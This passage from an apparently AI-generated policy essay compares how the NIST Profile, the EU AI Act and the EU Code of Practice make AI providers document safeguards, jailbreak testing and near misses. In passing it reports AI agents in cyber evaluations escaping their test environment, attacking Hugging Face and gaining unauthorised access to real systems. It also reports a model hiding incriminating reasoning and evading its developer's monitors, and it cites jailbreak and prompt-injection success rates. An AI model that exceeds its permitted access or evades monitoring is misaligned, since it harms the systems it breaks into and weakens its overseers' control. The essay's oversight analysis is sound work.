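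The Code's provisions on near misses answer part of this objection, because they require signatories to take account of a bypass even if it hurt nobody. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify systemic risks, and reassess their Frameworks if near misses suggest that a risk is no longer acceptable. Their reports on serious incidents must also include any patterns found in monitoring that are probably connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

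The Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own. The compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July was at least a near miss, and it should have led OpenAI to reconsider whether its test environment was secure. OpenAI blocked some of the routes the agents had used, but its cyber evaluations were running again two days later. The AI Office had no automatic way to learn of the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face.

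A duty to report every near miss would create other problems. The AI Office's small evaluation unit could not read thousands of reports about individual jailbreaks. Providers might also search less thoroughly for failures if each one meant more paperwork. EU aviation law does require airlines and pilots to report events that could have endangered an aircraft, but such events are much rarer than jailbreaks.

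Regular totals would be more practical. Every three months, a provider could report how many successful bypasses it had found for each of the four compulsory risks, how many conversations it had checked and how it had checked them. The AI Office could then tell whether a rise in bypasses came from a weaker safeguard or better monitoring. It could request these figures under its existing powers, without a change to the Code. The totals would still miss whatever the provider failed to detect, as with the German wiki, where outside researchers uncovered what the agents were doing.

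## Documented mitigations and what the record proves

An incident can show that a provider overestimated a safeguard, but only if the provider wrote down its estimate beforehand. The Profile, the AI Act and the Code all call for records of tests and release decisions, and they differ most in who reads them. An organisation that follows the Profile can keep these records private, while a signatory of the Code normally has to send the AI Office a detailed report by the time its model goes on the market.

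### What providers have to record

The NIST Generative AI Profile suggests several kinds of record. Under MS-2.9-002, an organisation documents details of a model such as its proposed use, limitations, training data, architecture, fine-tuning and evaluation data. Refusal training would come under fine-tuning, but the action does not mention filters or how well any safeguard resists attack. Under MG-1.3-001, the organisation documents the trade-offs and decisions behind a release, including whether to release the model in stages. This action applies to risks within the organisation's tolerance, so the record should explain why the organisation accepted a risk.

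Under MS-1.1-009, an organisation tracks the risks it cannot quantify and explains why it cannot, for example because the technology does not exist or the tests would cost too much. A company might write that it can't estimate how often future jailbreak methods will succeed. A reader would then know that good test results do not cover the whole risk.

GV-1.5-003 suggests a policy on how long to keep the history of tests. NIST does not propose a period, so a policy of deleting everything after a month would meet the suggestion. The Profile gives outsiders no right to see the records. A large customer might negotiate that right, since GV-6.1-006 suggests contract clauses that let an organisation evaluate its suppliers' processes.

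Annex XI of the AI Act is binding, and its Section 2 requires providers of models with systemic risk to describe their evaluation strategies and results in detail, including criteria, metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe the measures they took to conduct adversarial testing, and adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. Read literally, the entry on adversarial testing covers how a red team worked but not what it found. The findings probably belong under evaluation results, because Article 55 treats adversarial testing as part of evaluation. An external filter would come under another entry, on system architecture, which covers how the components fit together but not how well they work.

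The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* asks for much more. Its central record is the Model Report, in which a signatory justifies the release of a model to the AI Office. The Report must contain:

- a description of the model and its intended behaviour, including the topics it should refuse and its system prompt (Measure 7.1)
- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold (Measure 7.2)
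- all relevant evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and every safety mitigation with its limitations (Measure 7.3)
- any available reports from the required external evaluators, or a justification for not using any (Measure 7.4)
- changes that affect risk management more widely, such as reasoning that people find harder to read (Measure 7.5)

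Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update the Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, such as a near miss or a better method of evaluation. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. Six months is a long time in the development of jailbreaks, so the duty to update when the justification is undermined matters more. But that duty relies on the signatory to recognise that its own argument has failed, and then gives it a "reasonable amount of time" to update the Report. Only a deliberate change to a model requires an update before the new version goes on the market.

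| | Profile | AI Act, Annex XI | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main content | Model details, release decisions, unmeasured risks, test history | Evaluations, adversarial testing, adaptations, architecture | Justification for release, evidence, safeguards and their limits |
| Reader | The organisation itself | AI Office and national authorities, on request | AI Office; the public may get a summary |
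| Retention | The organisation decides | Ten years for the EU representative of a non-EU provider | At least ten years for the supporting documentation |

The ten-year period in the Code comes from Measure 10.1, which covers detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards. It does not expressly cover test transcripts, which can reveal more. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own cyber evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the three cases Anthropic found in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. A summary of test scores would probably not have revealed them. Signatories need to keep some transcripts because the AI Office can ask for a larger random sample, but the Code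 doesn't specify for how long.

### Whether a record can replace a guarantee

A certified guarantee requires little trust, because anyone who can follow the proof can check it. Nobody can yet produce such a proof for the safeguards of a large language model. A defender of the Code might argue that a good record can do much the same job if four conditions hold:

- The provider makes a specific claim about the model's risks and safeguards.
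- It gives the evidence for the claim.
- It names the circumstances in which the claim would fail.
- Someone who is able to disagree checks all of this.

Investors rely on a company's accounts for similar reasons. The accounts contain definite figures, and an auditor can refuse to approve them, even though nobody proves that the company is solvent.

The Code only partly ensures that the claim is specific. Measure 7.3 requires signatories to describe how their safeguards satisfy Measure 5.1, which requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust. A signatory therefore has to claim in writing that its safeguards can withstand attack, but it does not have to state how often or for how long.

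The requirements on evidence are stronger. The signatory must describe how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. The five random samples help the AI Office notice widespread errors. If half the transcripts in an evaluation are faulty, perhaps because the software kept crashing, the chance that at least one of the five is faulty is 97%. If only 2% are faulty, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, and the Office would need 149 samples to raise it to 95%. The five samples could therefore easily miss a rare but successful jailbreak.

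The most unusual requirement is to name the circumstances of failure. Anthropic's redacted *Risk Report* (August 2026) does something similar in public. It breaks the company's argument about misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) into numbered claims, such as the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. These doubts are useful to a critic but hard to act on, because no particular event would confirm them. A condition such as "an outside team finds a universal jailbreak in under 50 hours" would be a clearer signal to reassess the model.

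Incidents can change such a record even without a clear signal. Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that its assessment was partly due to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cyber evaluations. But Measure 7.2 covers only foreseeable conditions, so a new kind of jailbreak could defeat a safeguard without meeting any condition in the Model Report.

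An independent check is the hardest condition to satisfy. The AI Office can disagree with a provider, since it receives the Report without redactions (except where national security law requires them) and can run its own evaluations and impose fines. But it does not approve models in advance, so a model can be on sale before anyone at the Office has read the Report. A signatory acting in good faith can also deliver the full Report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one. A Report on 40 evaluations would contain at least 200 samples, some of which might record hours of work by an agent. The Office's small evaluation unit will have to choose which claims to check, and the Code has no provision for telling the public which ones it has checked.

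The public sees far less, because Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and lets them remove details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal commercial secrets. Outsiders can still look for gaps in the reasoning. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi noted that Opus 5 looked slightly better at virology than Mythos 5, and asked why Fable needed stricter biology filters than Opus 5. Anthropic had given reasons for rating Opus 5 as weaker overall, but an outsider would need the underlying results to judge them. Outsiders can also try to jailbreak a released model, though usually without access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

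A Model Report can therefore justify confidence in the claims that the AI Office has checked. For people outside the AI Office, the main reassurance is that the provider made its claims to a regulator that could punish it for lying.

### Anthropic's record for Claude Opus 5.5

Two signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, published safety documents for new models in September 2026. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic describes the model's cyber safeguards as "comparably robust" to those on Claude Fable 5.1. It reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and says it has temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms. This presumably means the filters block more harmless requests to miss fewer harmful ones.

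None of these statements includes a success rate, a number of attempts or a length of testing. Two safeguards can be comparably robust whether each fails once in 100,000 attempts or once in ten. The statement about jailbreaks also depends on what Anthropic counts as critical.

The filters matter more than usual for Opus 5.5 because, when Anthropic tested it as an agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8. If an attacker disguises a task well enough to avoid rerouting, Opus 5.5's own refusals are a relatively weak second defence.

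On every prompt injection evaluation Anthropic reports, Opus 5.5 performed similarly to Opus 5 or better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate for Opus 5 of 2.0% after 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack on browser agents succeeded in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% with 95% confidence.

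Measure 7.3 would require Anthropic to give the AI Office the results behind "comparably robust", which the summary omits. These would include the attacks it tried, how it scored them, random samples of the exchanges and each filter's known limitations. Anthropic would also have to compare the cyber risk with the safeguards on to the risk when the model's full abilities are drawn out.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and the non-profit research organisation METR, tested the model before release. The card's summary cites external findings to support Anthropic's conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research, but cites none in its passage on cyber safeguards. Measure 7.4 would require the Model Report to include any available reports from the evaluators, so the AI Office could see whether either group had attacked the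 filters.

### OpenAI's record for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September, is a short list of seven points. It gives no figures for Astra's resistance to jailbreaks or prompt injection and refers readers to the system card. It also does not state the circumstances in which OpenAI would reconsider the release, although Measure 7.2 would require this information.

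In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in production. The results therefore understate the deployed system's protection, but the card's section on jailbreaks does not measure by how much.

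The improvement may also look larger than it is. OpenAI acknowledges that the fixed set of jailbreaks in the card was designed to defeat earlier models, so those models are expected to score lower. If OpenAI built the cyber set in the same way, the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol has the same bias. OpenAI partly addressed the risk that a new model has simply learned to resist familiar attacks by taking half of the fixed prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data.

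A separate test used attackers that adapt over several turns. The attackers had n attempts, and OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it resisted all of them. This measures a safeguard's resistance to a persistent attacker better than the average success rate of single attempts does.

Astra improved in both prompt-injection tests, but Gray Swan's outside attacks succeeded more often than OpenAI's own automated ones. Against OpenAI's attacks, the share of indirect injections that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. At the remaining 0.21% success rate, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed about 3% of the time if attempts were independent. Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks against a version of Astra with safeguards enabled and estimated a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

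Opus 5's 2.0% on a Gray Swan test, where lower is better, can be compared with Astra's 8.5% only if the attacks and safeguards were the same. Measure 7.3 requires these details for evaluations relevant to systemic risk, so the AI Office should be able to make a comparison that readers cannot make from the public figures.

The Measure would also require random samples from each relevant evaluation. OpenAI added some examples of the model's reasoning to the card on 9 September, but picked them to illustrate particular behaviours. Random samples would give a better idea of what usually happened.

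OpenAI is more forthcoming about limitations. It states in both documents that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to. This behaviour weakens a safeguard that depends on reading the model's reasoning, and disclosing it provides the kind of information that Measures 7.3 and 7.5 call for. The card also has a dated log of changes, as an updated Model Report must. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test because it had configured the original evaluation wrongly.

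### Scoring providers against the Code

Outsiders who want to score providers against the Code must rely mostly on documents like these. The assessments of company risk thresholds that CSET cited in 2025 predate the Code, so they cannot show whether signatories follow it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, marks which passages derive from Measure 1.1 of the Code, which from California's law on frontier AI, and which from neither. An assessor could use the marked passages as a checklist for a real company's framework, but the template does not score any company.

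A score based on public documents would measure openness as much as compliance. A provider does not breach Measure 7.3 by leaving random samples out of its system card, because it owes them only to the AI Office. Two companies could send the Office equally thorough Reports and receive very different scores because one published more. Public documents vary a lot. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's much longer ones.

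Common rules for published jailbreak figures would make scores fairer. The European Commission says signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. Its members could agree that any public claim about jailbreaks must include the number of attempts and successes, the hours of testing and the safeguards that were on. OpenAI already publishes some of this for prompt injection, and none of it would tell an attacker how to write a jailbreak.

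### Paperwork and legal exposure

Critics can object that documentation rewards companies for writing about safety. For example, a company could fill in the blanks in METR's template and have a framework that follows the structure of the Code, but METR states that it does not believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. Writing also takes time from testing. A safety team of ten that spends a month on a Model Report loses ten person-months it could have spent attacking its own filters.

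Records are also useless unless someone acts on them. OpenAI had an alert on record two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but staff let the evaluation continue. By contrast, because Anthropic had kept its old transcripts, it could review them, find intrusions that had already happened, and correct its account of how its models behave.

The main reply to the objection is that a false or thin record is legally risky. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Signatories send Model Reports under a voluntary code, not in response to such a request, but the AI Office can formally request the same information. A provider that lied in the Report must then either repeat the lie and risk a fine, or correct it and reveal that the Report was false.

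How much this deters a provider depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company facing a maximum fine of €600 million could earn an extra €100 million by hiding a weakness and releasing a model a month early. The expected fine exceeds that gain only if the chance of being caught and fined the full amount is above one in six. A smaller fine would deter less, though the threat of withdrawal from the market adds to the deterrent.

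Legal risk also deters false records more effectively than vague ones. If a provider writes that 3,000 jailbreak attempts failed, the AI Office can ask for the transcripts and count the successes, but a claim that safeguards are "comparably robust" is much harder to disprove. A cautious lawyer might well prefer the vaguer wording, so the threat of fines could make some records less informative unless the AI Office treats a missing figure as incomplete information.
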